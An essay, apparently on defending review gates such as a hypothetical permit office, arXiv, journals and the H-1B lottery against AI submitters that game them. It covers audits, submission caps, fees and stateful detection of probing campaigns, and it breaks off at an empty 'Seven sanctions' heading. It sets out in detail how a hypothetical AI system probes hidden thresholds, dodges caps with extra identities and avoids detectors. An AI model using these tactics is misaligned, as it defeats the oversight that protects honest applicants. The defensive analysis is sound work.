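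The inspectors made 16,202 assessments against 113 indicators. Hospitals given surprise inspections fully met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A difference of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely given these results, and the researchers had expected about five.

But Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, so even the managers who knew the date had no formal incentive to prepare. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a gate where approval is worth $10,000 and an AI system can prepare at almost no cost.

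Other countries have adopted surprise inspections without much better evidence. The main US accreditation body has made unannounced visits since 2006, and Australia has required short-notice assessments since July 2023. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, found little research on whether such inspections work and are now studying two hospitals in Queensland. They list tricks hospitals can use when they know the date in advance, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty and distracting inspectors from problem areas.

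### What a submitter learns about the rate

An AI submitter with persistent memory will learn the audit rate even if the office doesn't publish it, as long as it can tell when an audit has taken place. At a 20% rate, the developer would have about 96 audits a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. After ten or eleven days without an audit, it would also have good reason to suspect that the audits had stopped.

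The office could choose not to tell submitters about audits they pass. This would make the audit rate harder to learn but could also weaken the deterrent. In Brazil, Avis and colleagues found that each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station, which could spread the news, but found no such effect in towns without local media.

Publishing the audit rate can also reassure people who had overestimated their risk of being audited. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every mayor information about neighboring audits, the effect on corruption was small, because some mayors raised their estimates of the risk and others lowered them. If the rate is high enough to deter gaming, the office should publish it, since this warns newcomers and makes a later cut harder to hide, but the office can still keep its risk criteria secret.

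If the office published a rate of 5%, first-time applicants would learn that gaming the review is worth the risk, which the AI system would already know. An office that can do only 50 audits a month might do better to concentrate them, as the highway patrol did in Lazear's example. For instance, it could announce that it will audit 21% of hillside projects, if there are no more than about 235 of those a month, but it would then have no audits left to maintain a minimum rate for other projects.

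### Paying for audits of honest applicants

If deterrence works, nearly everyone the office audits is honest, and even a clean audit burdens them. Indonesian villagers spent time at extra meetings, and the EPA warned carmakers that its additional tests could take longer and put more miles on their test vehicles. The developer can plan for about eight audits a month, but a homeowner has a one-in-five chance of an unexpected delay.

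Charging applicants for their own audits would penalize honest applicants at random. It would be fairer to spread the cost across all applicants, since they all benefit from effective review. If each audit costs the office $1,000 and the applicant $500 in time and delay, a $300 fee on every application would pay for 200 audits a month and compensate everyone who passes one.

False accusations are a more serious drawback. Suppose submitters game 1% of applications and audits wrongly find gaming in 2% of honest ones. At a 20% audit rate, the office would audit two gamed applications a month and catch one. It would also audit 198 honest applications and wrongly accuse about four applicants, who would each face a $90,000 penalty. If the audits deterred more gaming, an even larger share of the accusations would be false.

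Before penalizing anyone, the office should therefore have a second auditor examine the evidence without having read the first auditor's conclusions. This would let a few more guilty submitters escape. If the second auditor confirmed nine out of ten correct findings, d would fall from 50% to 45%, and the office would have to audit just over 22% of applications instead of 20%.

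## Limiting, delaying and charging for resubmissions

An AI submitter learns from decisions, so a gatekeeper can slow its learning by giving it fewer of them. A cap limits how many submissions it can make in a given period, a waiting period spaces them out, and a fee makes each one cost money. These measures also burden honest submitters, especially those with many good projects or little cash.

### A cap of two applications a month

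Suppose the permit office allows each operator two applications a month and counts rejected ones. The developer's AI system then gets six readings a month instead of 120, and everything takes it 20 times as long to learn:

| What the AI system wants to learn | Applications needed | Time at 40 a month | Time at two a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight thresholds, from bare verdicts | 80 | 2 months | 3 years 4 months |
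| The same, if 10% of verdicts are wrong | 151 | Almost 4 months | Over 6 years |
| All eight thresholds, from broad categories | 40 | 1 month | 20 months |
| All eight thresholds, from named faults | 10 | About a week | 5 months |
| Whether a typical reviewer is lenient, from named votes | About 110 | About 3 months | About 4½ years |

Some of these searches might never finish, because reviewers change jobs and cities change their codes. The cap also lets the office write more helpful letters. Even if the letters name the faults, the AI system needs five months to find the thresholds under the cap, longer than it needs now with bare verdicts. But a cap is little use if a single letter states all the required values, or if the city publishes every applicant's outcome.

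The main problem with a cap of two a month is that it would block 38 of the developer's 40 real projects. Those 38 are worth $380,000 to the developer, at $10,000 each, and the city would lose the buildings. The office could instead cap refilings and leave first applications unlimited. That would stop anyone from refiling one plan until a lenient panel approved it, but it would hardly slow the AI system's learning, because the system also gets a verdict on each first application.

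Waiting periods have a similar weakness. If applicants had to wait three months before refiling a rejected plan, the AI system would test the next threshold on another project. If the office instead made the developer wait three months after any rejection before filing anything, the AI system could file 40 plans together and learn from all of them before the wait began. By the earlier calculation for monthly decisions, it would need four such batches, so the search would take about a year. An honest developer would also spend most of that year waiting, since at least one of 40 plans would almost certainly be rejected.

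### Why noisy review rewards persistence

Caps, waits and fees are also meant to discourage people from resubmitting weak work until it gets through. Suppose an undeserving plan has a 10% chance of approval from any one of the permit office's panels. If the applicant refiles it unchanged and draws a new panel each time, the chance of at least one approval is 19% within two attempts and 52% within seven.

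Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, work out how far this can go. In each round, an author chooses between a prestigious conference and a venue that accepts everything. Acceptance is worth V at the conference and 1 at the other venue, and each round of delay multiplies its value by η, a number below 1 that measures her patience. If she already knows how good her paper is, a rejection teaches her nothing, so she either never submits it to the conference or keeps submitting it until the conference accepts it. She does the latter if her chance of acceptance in each round is above:

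(1 − η) / (V − η)

Suppose the developer can put up a small building that is sure to get a permit and is worth $5,000, or try for a larger one worth $10,000. V is then 2. If the delay from each rejection reduces the project's value by only 1%, the developer will keep refiling a plan with a 1% chance of approval. If a waiting period raises that loss to 10%, a plan needs at least a 9% chance of approval to be worth filing. Zhang and colleagues' model has no fee, but one is easy to add. A $500 fee per filing, without the longer wait, would raise the minimum chance from 1% to about 11%.

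As a result, the worst paper that authors find worth submitting can be well below the conference's official bar, and the conference will eventually accept it. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the resubmission gap. It grows with the conference's prestige, the authors' patience and the reviewers' inaccuracy. A conference usually has to set its bar above the quality it wants, so in each round it rejects many papers that it later accepts. Borderline papers create much of the reviewing work because authors resubmit them so often.

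Zhang and colleagues also tested limits on resubmission, in an analysis they call preliminary. The limits reduced the amount of reviewing, though sometimes only marginally, without lowering the conference's quality. Better reviews helped more reliably than additional ones, and more than three reviews per paper rarely improved results.

Fees and delays work best when submitters know their own chances, and a homeowner often doesn't. The AI system may predict its chances quite well, but that makes these measures less useful against gaming. If it has learned to write plans that pass nine times out of ten, neither a $500 fee nor a three-month wait will keep it from filing them.

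A fee could still make learning the reviewer's thresholds expensive, but a developer that files often could recover the money quickly. At $500 each, 80 extra filings would cost $40,000. If gaming the review then saved the developer $3,000 per application, as rewriting the report did in the drainage example, the developer would recover the $40,000 within 14 applications, or about ten days. It could also avoid the extra fees by testing the thresholds on plans it was going to file anyway.

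### Current limits at journals, conferences and funders

Several institutions have recently introduced caps, mostly because AI has made submissions easy to produce. The largest is at arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv would limit how often anyone could submit, starting October 1, 2026. ArXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these had led to almost 9,000 support tickets. She called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI.

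arXiv lets each submitter send two papers per calendar month and have three active at once. According to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, a rejected paper counts towards the monthly limit because moderators still had to read it. A paper does not count if the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it. A permit office should be careful about copying that exception, because an AI system could withdraw a plan after a reviewer questioned the drainage, keep what it had learned and file again.

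Another reason, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, was that a small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers, which took up moderators' time and delayed other people's papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

The cap has not yet reduced total submissions to arXiv. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen faster without it. A limit per person also doesn't stop the total from growing as more people submit.

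In November 2026, the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limited authors to three submissions in any 12 months and allowed one waiver a year for a fourth. The editors reported that submissions had risen 19% in a year and that one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepts at most six applications per lead researcher per calendar year, including resubmissions. NIH (2025) had found that AI tools enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

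For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers. The organizers randomly reject any papers still over the limit at the deadline, so authors have good reason to choose their best 20 themselves. Each author may also submit only one paper that has no author with a previous publication at a major machine learning venue. In a post explaining the policy, ICLR's organizers wrote that about 20% of the previous year's papers had no author on the list of reviewers. They rejected a quarter of those without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the program committee. AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference, has set limits of 12 papers for established authors and three for newcomers.

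To compare these limits, it helps to ask how long one person would need to collect 80 decisions, the number the permit office's AI system needs from bare verdicts:

| Institution | Limit | Whose allowance a submission uses | Time to collect 80 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | The submitter's | 3 years 4 months |
| ICLR | 20 a year | Every author's | 4 years |
| AISTATS | 12 a year | Every author's | About 7 years |
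| NIH | 6 a year | Each lead researcher's | About 13 years |
| American Journal of Political Science | 3 in 12 months | Every author's | About 27 years |

These institutions justified their caps mainly by the volume of submissions, and none presented its cap as protection against submitters that learn the reviewer. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, specifically limits repeated attempts, but the reason was also volume. Shah (2026) reports in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* that in April 2026 the ERC's president announced tighter limits on reapplying, at a time when each review panel was handling over 250 proposals, up from between 50 and 150. The ERC partly reversed the limits after researchers objected.

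### The harmonic quota for coauthored work

A cap on submissions per author needs a rule for whose allowance a coauthored paper uses. Because arXiv counts only the person who submits, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different coauthors submit. Counting a paper in full against every author prevents this, but, as Shah points out, a senior researcher who has reached the cap then blocks junior coauthors who have hardly used their allowance. Dividing each paper's count equally among its authors would encourage them to add extra names. With an allowance of two papers, someone who put five names on every paper could submit ten.

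Shah proposes a "harmonic quota", under which the charge falls more slowly as the number of authors grows. The organizers choose N₁, the number of papers a person may submit alone, and N∞, the most anyone could submit with an unlimited number of coauthors. Each author starts with a budget of N₁. A paper with a authors costs each of them:

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / H_a

Here H_a is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, a solo paper counts as 1 toward its author's limit, and a paper with five authors counts as 0.49 toward each author's limit. An author can therefore submit two solo papers or four five-author papers.

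The formula uses harmonic numbers to match how people divide credit among coauthors. In a model that earlier researchers checked against surveys, the lead author gets 1/H_a of the credit, which is 44% when there are five authors. Someone who added four unnecessary names to each of her papers could submit four papers instead of two, but would earn only 1.75 papers' worth of credit, less than the 2 she would earn by working alone. If the charge were split equally among coauthors, she could submit ten papers and earn 4.4 papers' worth.

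Trading authorship is not worthwhile either. If two solo authors add each other to one paper each, the two papers use 2.8 units of their combined budget instead of 2. Shah proves that padding author lists never raises a lead author's total credit above what she could earn alone. Authors in other positions can gain at most one extra paper's worth of credit.

The proof assumes that extra names dilute the reward, but a building permit is worth $10,000 to the developer however many companies sign the application. If the office adopted the harmonic quota with the same settings, the developer could list four partner firms on every application and file four plans a month instead of two, at no loss. Charging every name in full would be safer for permits.

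### Productive submitters and returned quota

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the amount of science on record to moderators' time, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from one question to the next in days, and that people are still choosing the questions.

The editors of the American Journal of Political Science reply that they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles there in 12 months. ICLR's organizers similarly note that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none had more than 20 accepted. But these figures describe the past, and Avasthi argues that honest research has become faster. It is also misleading to compare a cap on submissions with a count of publications, because most good journals reject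 most of what they receive. If a journal accepted one submission in ten at random, an author with six papers would have a 47% chance of publishing at least one, and a cap of three would cut that to 27%.

Shah suggests that journals give authors back some of their quota when a submission succeeds. If the permit office had a cap of two filings a month and gave back the full quota used by each approved plan, a builder whose plans passed 90% of the time could file an average of 20 a month, as long as decisions came quickly.

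However, an AI system also learns from approvals, and with full returns, approved filings wouldn't count against the cap. The system could start from a plan that passed and lower one criterion in small steps until the office rejected it. Narrowing a threshold to 1/32 of its range this way takes about 16 filings but only one rejection. With two rejections a month, the system could locate all eight thresholds to that precision in four months, compared with 20 months under the plain cap.

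Returning half the quota would be a reasonable compromise. The AI system's search would then take about 15 months, though the honest builder could file only three or four plans a month.

### Poor submitters and borrowed names

A $500 fee is a small expense for the developer but could stop a homeowner from correcting her plan and trying again. Shah reports that the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 dealt with this by charging $100 per paper but waiving the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. The permit office could similarly waive the fee for everyone's first two applications each year. A homeowner would usually pay nothing, while the developer would pay for 478 of its 480 applications, or $239,000 a year. The office could also refund the fee after an approval, but that would again let an AI system learn from approvals for free.

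Exemptions and caps both reward filing under several names. A flat fee does not, because each new company would have to pay it too. If the first two applications are free, the developer can set up a new company for every two projects and never pay the fee. Under a cap of two applications a month, 20 companies would let it file all 40 of its plans in one month. If each company cost $500 to set up, the developer could get around the cap for a one-time cost of less than $10,000.

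The twenty small builders who share one vendor's AI system and its memory would not even need extra companies, because each is already within the cap.

Institutions have tried to make extra names harder to obtain. The American Journal of Political Science forbids authors from creating multiple profiles and requires them to declare that every coauthor is within the limit. Gault reports that arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author since January 2026. ICLR's limit on newcomers also makes new identities less useful, but the organizers admit that the limit gives qualified researchers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on work they did not do. The organizers are watching for this and have asked people to report it.

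A permit office could count each application against the allowance of the landowner or the licensed engineer, as well as that of the company that files it. Getting more engineers' licenses is much harder than setting up more companies, but an engineer with many honest clients would soon run out of allowance. The office would do better to work out which applications come from the same AI system, whatever names are on them.

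## Detecting resubmissions that probe the gate

Probing means submitting an application to learn how the gate decides rather than to get it approved. A probing campaign is a series of such applications, each based on the replies to earlier ones. Each application may be complete and competent, so a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to be suspicious. The permit office can recognize a campaign only if it keeps old applications, works out which ones share a source, and reads them in order.

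### Signs of a campaign

Suppose the office's undisclosed minimum for a drain is 340 liters a second, and the developer's AI system looks for it by binary search. It files plans with drains of 512, 256, 384, 320, 352, 336, 344, 340, 338 and 339 liters a second. The office approves the five plans at 512, 384, 352, 344 and 340. A homeowner whose plan fails at 300 might try 350, get her permit and start digging.

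The AI system's plans are nearly identical and differ only in the size of the drain. The drain shrinks after every approval and grows after every rejection, so the changes follow the verdicts rather than the needs of the site. The changes get smaller, from 256 liters to one, as the plans converge on the threshold. The developer never builds under any of its five permits.

The submitter's behavior after an approval is the most telling sign of probing. Honest applicants also enlarge a drain after a rejection, but they usually stop once they have a permit. The AI system asked for a smaller drain after each of its five approvals.

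Each sign can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical plans that differ in one respect | A builder puts the same house on many plots | Whether the difference suits the plot |
| Changes that follow the verdict | An owner trims her costs after an approval | Whether she builds the cheaper version |
| Approvals never used | A loan or a sale fell through | Bank or sale records |
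| Convergence on a threshold | A homeowner who gets bare rejections enlarges her drain bit by bit | Whether she stops at the first approval |

The office's own letters can cause the last of these, so the office should expect more false alarms on the criteria it explains least in those letters. Unused approvals are strong evidence, but the office can only identify them late because owners may take months to start building.

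Some filings serve a real project, and the AI system also learns from them. They are not probing as defined here, and the office has little reason to object to a plan that somebody intends to build.

### Stateful detection

The method for finding such series comes from work on protecting image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph can submit thousands of slightly altered copies, using each answer to choose the next alteration. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that looks for the series instead of judging each image separately. The detector is "stateful" because it remembers earlier images.

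Chen and colleagues' detector stores each account's recent images in a compressed form that gives similar-looking images similar numbers. It raises an alarm if a new image's average distance from the 50 most similar stored images falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm.

Two standard attacks on this system always succeeded eventually, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms. Both averages equal one alarm for every 51 images, which is about the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier images before each alarm. If the service closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts. The defense therefore depends on making accounts hard to obtain, for example by requiring a valid credit card or phone number. Chen and colleagues also suggest allowing a random number of further queries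 before closing an account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered the alarm.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares each image with those from every account. It reduces each image to a small set of hashes. Two versions of one image share most of their hashes, but nobody can rebuild the image from them. The system detected most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. Li, Shan and colleagues suggest deleting the records every day or two to save storage.

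A permit office would have to keep its records much longer, because the developer's AI system takes two months to find all eight thresholds. Storage is no obstacle, since the office receives only 12,000 applications a year. The office would also need to detect the probing early. If the AI system looked for one threshold at a time, at ten filings each, a detector that waited for 50 similar plans would react only after the system had found five thresholds.

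Checking only for similarity wrongly flags honest inputs that look alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that most of Blacklight's false alarms came from security-camera stills, which show the same scene repeatedly. They added a second test for whether the classifier's confidence changes systematically from one image to the next. It does when someone chooses each image in response to the classifier's last output, but not when the images are camera stills.

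On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the second test helped cut the average false-positive rate to 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. The new detector caught nearly all of the attack images, while Blacklight caught 91%. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight for accuracy, its false positives disappeared, but it caught only 54% of the attack images.

A builder who files the same house plan for 30 plots submits similar plans for an innocent reason, like a security camera that sends similar images to a classifier. Her plans don't change in response to verdicts, so the office should test for both similarity and response to verdicts before it suspects anyone. Lee and colleagues wait for 15 similar images before running their second test. After 15 submissions to the permit office, an AI system would already have found one threshold and be halfway to finding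 the next.

### A detection procedure

The permit office could look for campaigns in five steps:

1. Keep every application, including rejected and withdrawn ones, with its date, the verdict and the letter the office sent.
2. Compare each new application with the earlier ones. Software can compare figures such as drain capacity directly, and use fingerprints for text and drawings.
3. Link applications that may share a source, using the operator, landowner, engineer, payment account, content and timing.
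4. Score each linked series, not each application, for the signs above.
5. Send the highest-scoring series to a person, who reads the applications in order and can ask the applicant what they are for.

A simple score would count how often a submitter asked for less after an approval without changing the rest of the plan. The drain search above scores five. The office should use its own recent records to choose a cutoff that few honest series reach. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that thresholds set once on early weeks of chat traffic gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against a target of 1%.

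### Linking filings that share a source

AI companies have recently had to link accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has a different purpose from probing a gate, but the detection problem is similar because a single request can look harmless and the pattern appears only across accounts.

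In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Anthropic also used network addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

In a study of query monitoring, Khilar tested what a company without such data can learn from the requests alone. Khilar planted simulated campaigns in real chat traffic and looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together. Checks on individual accounts caught almost none of the campaigns. The group check caught simple ones in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

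When the first version of the group check raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Khilar therefore treats a flagged group as a starting point for review.

This method can detect a campaign only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. Honest groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. The campaign must also make up a fairly large share of all accounts. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable at shares of 2.5% or below. The twenty small builders who share one vendor's AI system are only about 2% of the permit office's monthly applicants, if everyone else files once, so the office probably could not find them from the content of their plans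 alone.

Content becomes more useful once other evidence has identified part of a group. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full set, though this test assumed that the defender knew how many accounts the campaign had.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, does something similar with timing. If a program runs eight workers across 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once. Forty independent customers would not take turns like that. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked a remaining member above an unrelated account at least 92% of the time for several kinds of group.

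One of the groups was a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts, and it looked just like a campaign. In Khilar's words, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." The permit office would also have far less timing data, since it gets 40 plans a month rather than thousands of requests an hour. The office might still notice that plans under several names always arrive within minutes of a decision.

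Payment accounts and verified identities are therefore the office's best way to link submissions to the people behind them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from proofs and experiments on AI services that a record of past requests gives lasting protection only if the service can reliably link those requests to whoever combines the answers, or has another independent check. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make such records more useful. A permit office already knows who owns each plot and which engineer signed each drawing, so it starts with better links than most websites have.

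### Nine right flags and twenty wrong ones

Suppose that 10 of the office's 1,000 monthly applications belong to probing campaigns, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags nine of the 10 probing applications and about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 31% of its flags are right. Honest applications outnumber probing ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate produces many wrong flags.

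A flag should therefore trigger only steps that do little harm to an honest applicant. The office can have a person read the series, or add the application to its risk-based audits. It should not reject an application, delay it for long or name the applicant to other offices because of a flag. Automatically rejecting every flagged application would turn away almost 240 honest ones a year.

Human review improves these numbers with a modest amount of work. Checking 29 flags at two hours each would take 58 hours a month. If the person confirms 90% of the right flags and clears 90% of the wrong ones, about eight right and two wrong remain. That is accurate enough to justify a deep audit or a conversation with the applicant. Sanctions such as a $90,000 penalty need evidence about the particular case, because two false accusations a month would be far too many.

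Even honest frequent filers will collect wrong flags. A homeowner who files one honest application has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. A developer that files 40 honest applications a month has a 55% chance of at least one wrong flag in any given month, and would on average collect three in less than four months. The office should judge flags as a share of a submitter's filings and avoid any rule that acts on the third flag.

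The office can also accept a less sensitive detector, because a campaign gives it several chances to catch the submitter. Suppose all ten campaign applications come from one submitter. A detector that had a 50% chance of catching each one, but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the other applications, would produce about five correct flags and two wrong ones. If its misses were independent, it would miss all ten about once in 1,000 campaigns. The actual rate would be higher, because a detector that misses one plan is likely to miss others like it.

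Khilar's timing paper cites an AI provider's claim that its classifiers for detecting distillation have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the permit office would make nine correct flags and at most one false one. But the accounts in Anthropic's case averaged more than 650 exchanges each, while the office has only two plans a month by which to judge a small builder.

### Publishers' checks for duplicate manuscripts

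Scientific journals generally forbid authors from submitting a manuscript to two journals at once, but for a long time editors could not see what other journals had received. In October 2023, the publishers' association STM began piloting a shared check for duplicate submissions as part of its Integrity Hub. *A community-driven boost for research integrity*, on Elsevier's website, describes it as the first system to find duplicates across journals, publishers and submission systems.

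*The Research Integrity Hub* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024) reports that 12 publishers had connected more than 150 journals by May 2024. It gives a volume of 20,000 manuscripts a month, of which just over 1%, or at least 200, were duplicates. The Elsevier article also gives a duplicate rate of 1%, but for a volume of 35,000 manuscripts, or about 350 duplicates.

The Hub as a whole has grown since then. STM (2026) reports that more than 50 publishers use it to screen 200,000 papers a month, and that it intercepts about 1,000 of them suspected of coming from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. The Hub combines 20 automated tools with targeted manual review, much as the permit office would send flagged series to a person.

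People usually submit duplicates to save time, not to learn how an editor decides. The check for duplicates is still relevant to probing because it gives competing institutions a way to compare confidential documents. Two copies of one manuscript are easier to recognize, though, than a series of plans revised in response to verdicts.

### One person, one chance in the H-1B lottery

The United States limits new H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs, to 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Employers register the people they want to hire, and the government holds a lottery if there are too many. Until 2024, each registration was entered separately, so a person registered by five employers had five chances.

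*FY 2024 H-1B Data*, from the human resources association SHRM, reports that visa registrations for people who had multiple registrations rose by 147% in a single year. The immigration agency suspected that some employers were working together to improve one person's odds of selection, and it opened extensive fraud investigations.

In February 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began drawing people instead of registrations. Under DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), each person counts once however many employers register them, and a passport requirement helps the agency recognize the same person. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the totals and the numbers for people with several registrations, and subtraction gives the last column:

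| Fiscal year of the lottery | Eligible registrations | For people with several | For people with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, by registration | 758,994 | 408,891 | 350,103 |
| 2025, by person | 470,342 | 47,314 | 423,028 |
| 2026, by person | 343,981 | 7,828 | 336,153 |

Multiple registrations fell by 88% in the first year and by 98% over two years. The number of people with a single registration rose by about 73,000 in the first year, probably in part because people who would once have had several now had one. The investigations may also have discouraged some employers, so the new lottery may not explain the whole drop in multiple registrations.

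The lottery has since changed again. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), people at the highest wage level enter the draw four times and those at the lowest enter once. Each person still counts only once toward the cap, however many employers register them.

DHS did not have to prove which employers were colluding, because extra registrations no longer improved anyone's chances. The permit office could get a similar benefit by keeping one record per plot of land. A developer can set up a new company in a day, but the plot stays the same, so a rejected plan resubmitted under another name would go into the plot's existing file.

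One record per plot would do less against probing, because an AI system can spread its search over many plots.

### Separate applicants with a shared memory

The twenty small builders are a hard case for any detector. Each files two plans a month for real houses, and none refiles anything unusual. If their vendor's AI system uses its shared memory to choose each plan's drain size, the office can see the search only by putting all twenty builders' plans in order.

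Similar writing is poor evidence of a shared memory. Many applicants may use the same popular AI model, which would give their plans the same phrasing and layout even if the model kept nothing between customers. The office should look for plans that change in response to other applicants' verdicts. If one builder's plan fails with a drain of 320 liters a second and another builder's next plan has a drain of 336, that could be chance. If this happens month after month, the builders' AIs probably share a memory. This inference holds only if the office sends each verdict to the applicant alone, because anyone could respond to published verdicts.

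The office's application form could also require applicants to name any AI system that prepared the plan and state whether it uses other clients' outcomes. Honest vendors would answer, giving the office a firmer link than statistics could.

A shared memory does not prove misconduct, and some builders may not know that the vendor pools their results. The office could count builders who share a memory as one submitter, but it should not accuse them of running a campaign together.

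### Pooling records between institutions

A campaign can also span several gates. If ten neighboring cities apply the same undisclosed state thresholds, a campaign that uses 80 filings to find them might look like eight unremarkable applications in each city. The cities would have to compare records to notice it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities for a similar reason.

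But pooling makes the base-rate problem worse. One office with 1,000 applications has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and ten such offices together have about 50 million. If unrelated applications resemble each other by chance at a constant rate, the offices would find 100 times as many false matches among ten times as many applications, so they would need a stricter similarity cutoff than any one of them uses alone.

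Privacy also limits what institutions can pool. Chen and colleagues warn that storing people's queries longer than necessary puts their privacy at risk, and the GDPR generally requires institutions to delete personal data they no longer need. This conflicts with a cap on applications, which slows the search and so forces the office to keep records longer to detect it. At two applications a month, the search for eight thresholds would last more than three years. The office could delete the plans after a year and keep only their fingerprints, the eight measured values and the verdicts.

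Institutions can also exchange fingerprints instead of documents. This protects the contents fairly well, but anyone who already has a document can compute its fingerprint and learn that another institution has received it. STM promises on its *Integrity Hub* page to respect data-privacy law when publishers check submissions together.

Fingerprints are enough to find duplicates, but finding campaigns also requires the verdicts. Sharing verdicts could hurt honest submitters, because an author is free to send a rejected paper to another journal, and the editor there might be less willing to read it if she knew about the rejection. A shared service could hold the verdicts without showing them to its members, and tell an institution only that a series of submissions needs a person's attention.

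## Penalizing AI submitters caught gaming

Once the permit office confirms a case of gaming, it has to decide whom to penalize and how heavily. An AI system can't pay a fine, so a penalty deters gaming only if it falls on someone who can change how the system files applications.

### Whom a penalty can reach

The account that filed the application is the easiest target for a penalty, but if the office closes it, the operator can open another in a minute.

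The operator is usually a better target for penalties than the AI system. It chose the system, benefits from the permit, and has money, land and other applications at stake.

The system's vendor may be the only party able to fix it, especially if twenty small builders all use it. But the office normally deals only with applicants, and may be unable to tell whether the gaming began with the vendor's design or the operator's instructions. If its rules allowed, the office could require vendors to register any system that prepares applications, and refuse applications from a system it had suspended, so that the vendor would lose customers.

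A penalty can also change the system. The system can record in its memory what the office punished, and a vendor that trains on its customers' outcomes can use the penalty to discourage similar behavior. The office controls neither process. It could order the developer to delete everything its system had learned from a probing campaign, but couldn't be sure that no copy survived.

### Why closing a free account fails

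Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. Suppose an offense brings in income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f. The offender's expected utility is:

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

U is the value the offender places on each amount of money. An offender who cares only about the average result expects a profit of Y − pf, so the expected fine, pf, must exceed the gain, Y, to deter them. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than ten times the gain, or nine times if the office also revokes the approval, as in the audit example.

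If the only penalty for gaming is closing a free account, the penalty f is zero. Even if the office caught every gamed application and revoked the approval, the developer would lose only what it had gained by gaming. If the developer had to set up a new company for $500 each time it was caught, a 10% risk of being caught would make the expected penalty $50.

Losing an account hurts more if it carries a privilege that a new account lacks. Suppose established applicants get fast review, which saves the developer $1,000 per application. Losing fast review for three months would cost the developer $120,000, even without a fine. The same sanction would barely affect a homeowner, but she has far fewer chances to game the review.

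Becker points out that if offenders care only about the average result, society can save money by catching fewer of them and fining them more. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and permit officials might be just as reluctant to impose one. A large fine is also useless against a company that owns almost nothing, so the office could hold the landowner liable as well or take a deposit from frequent filers.

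Becker also cites evidence that criminals respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model means they like risk. An AI system that maximizes its operator's average profit would respond equally to both.

### Seven sanctions

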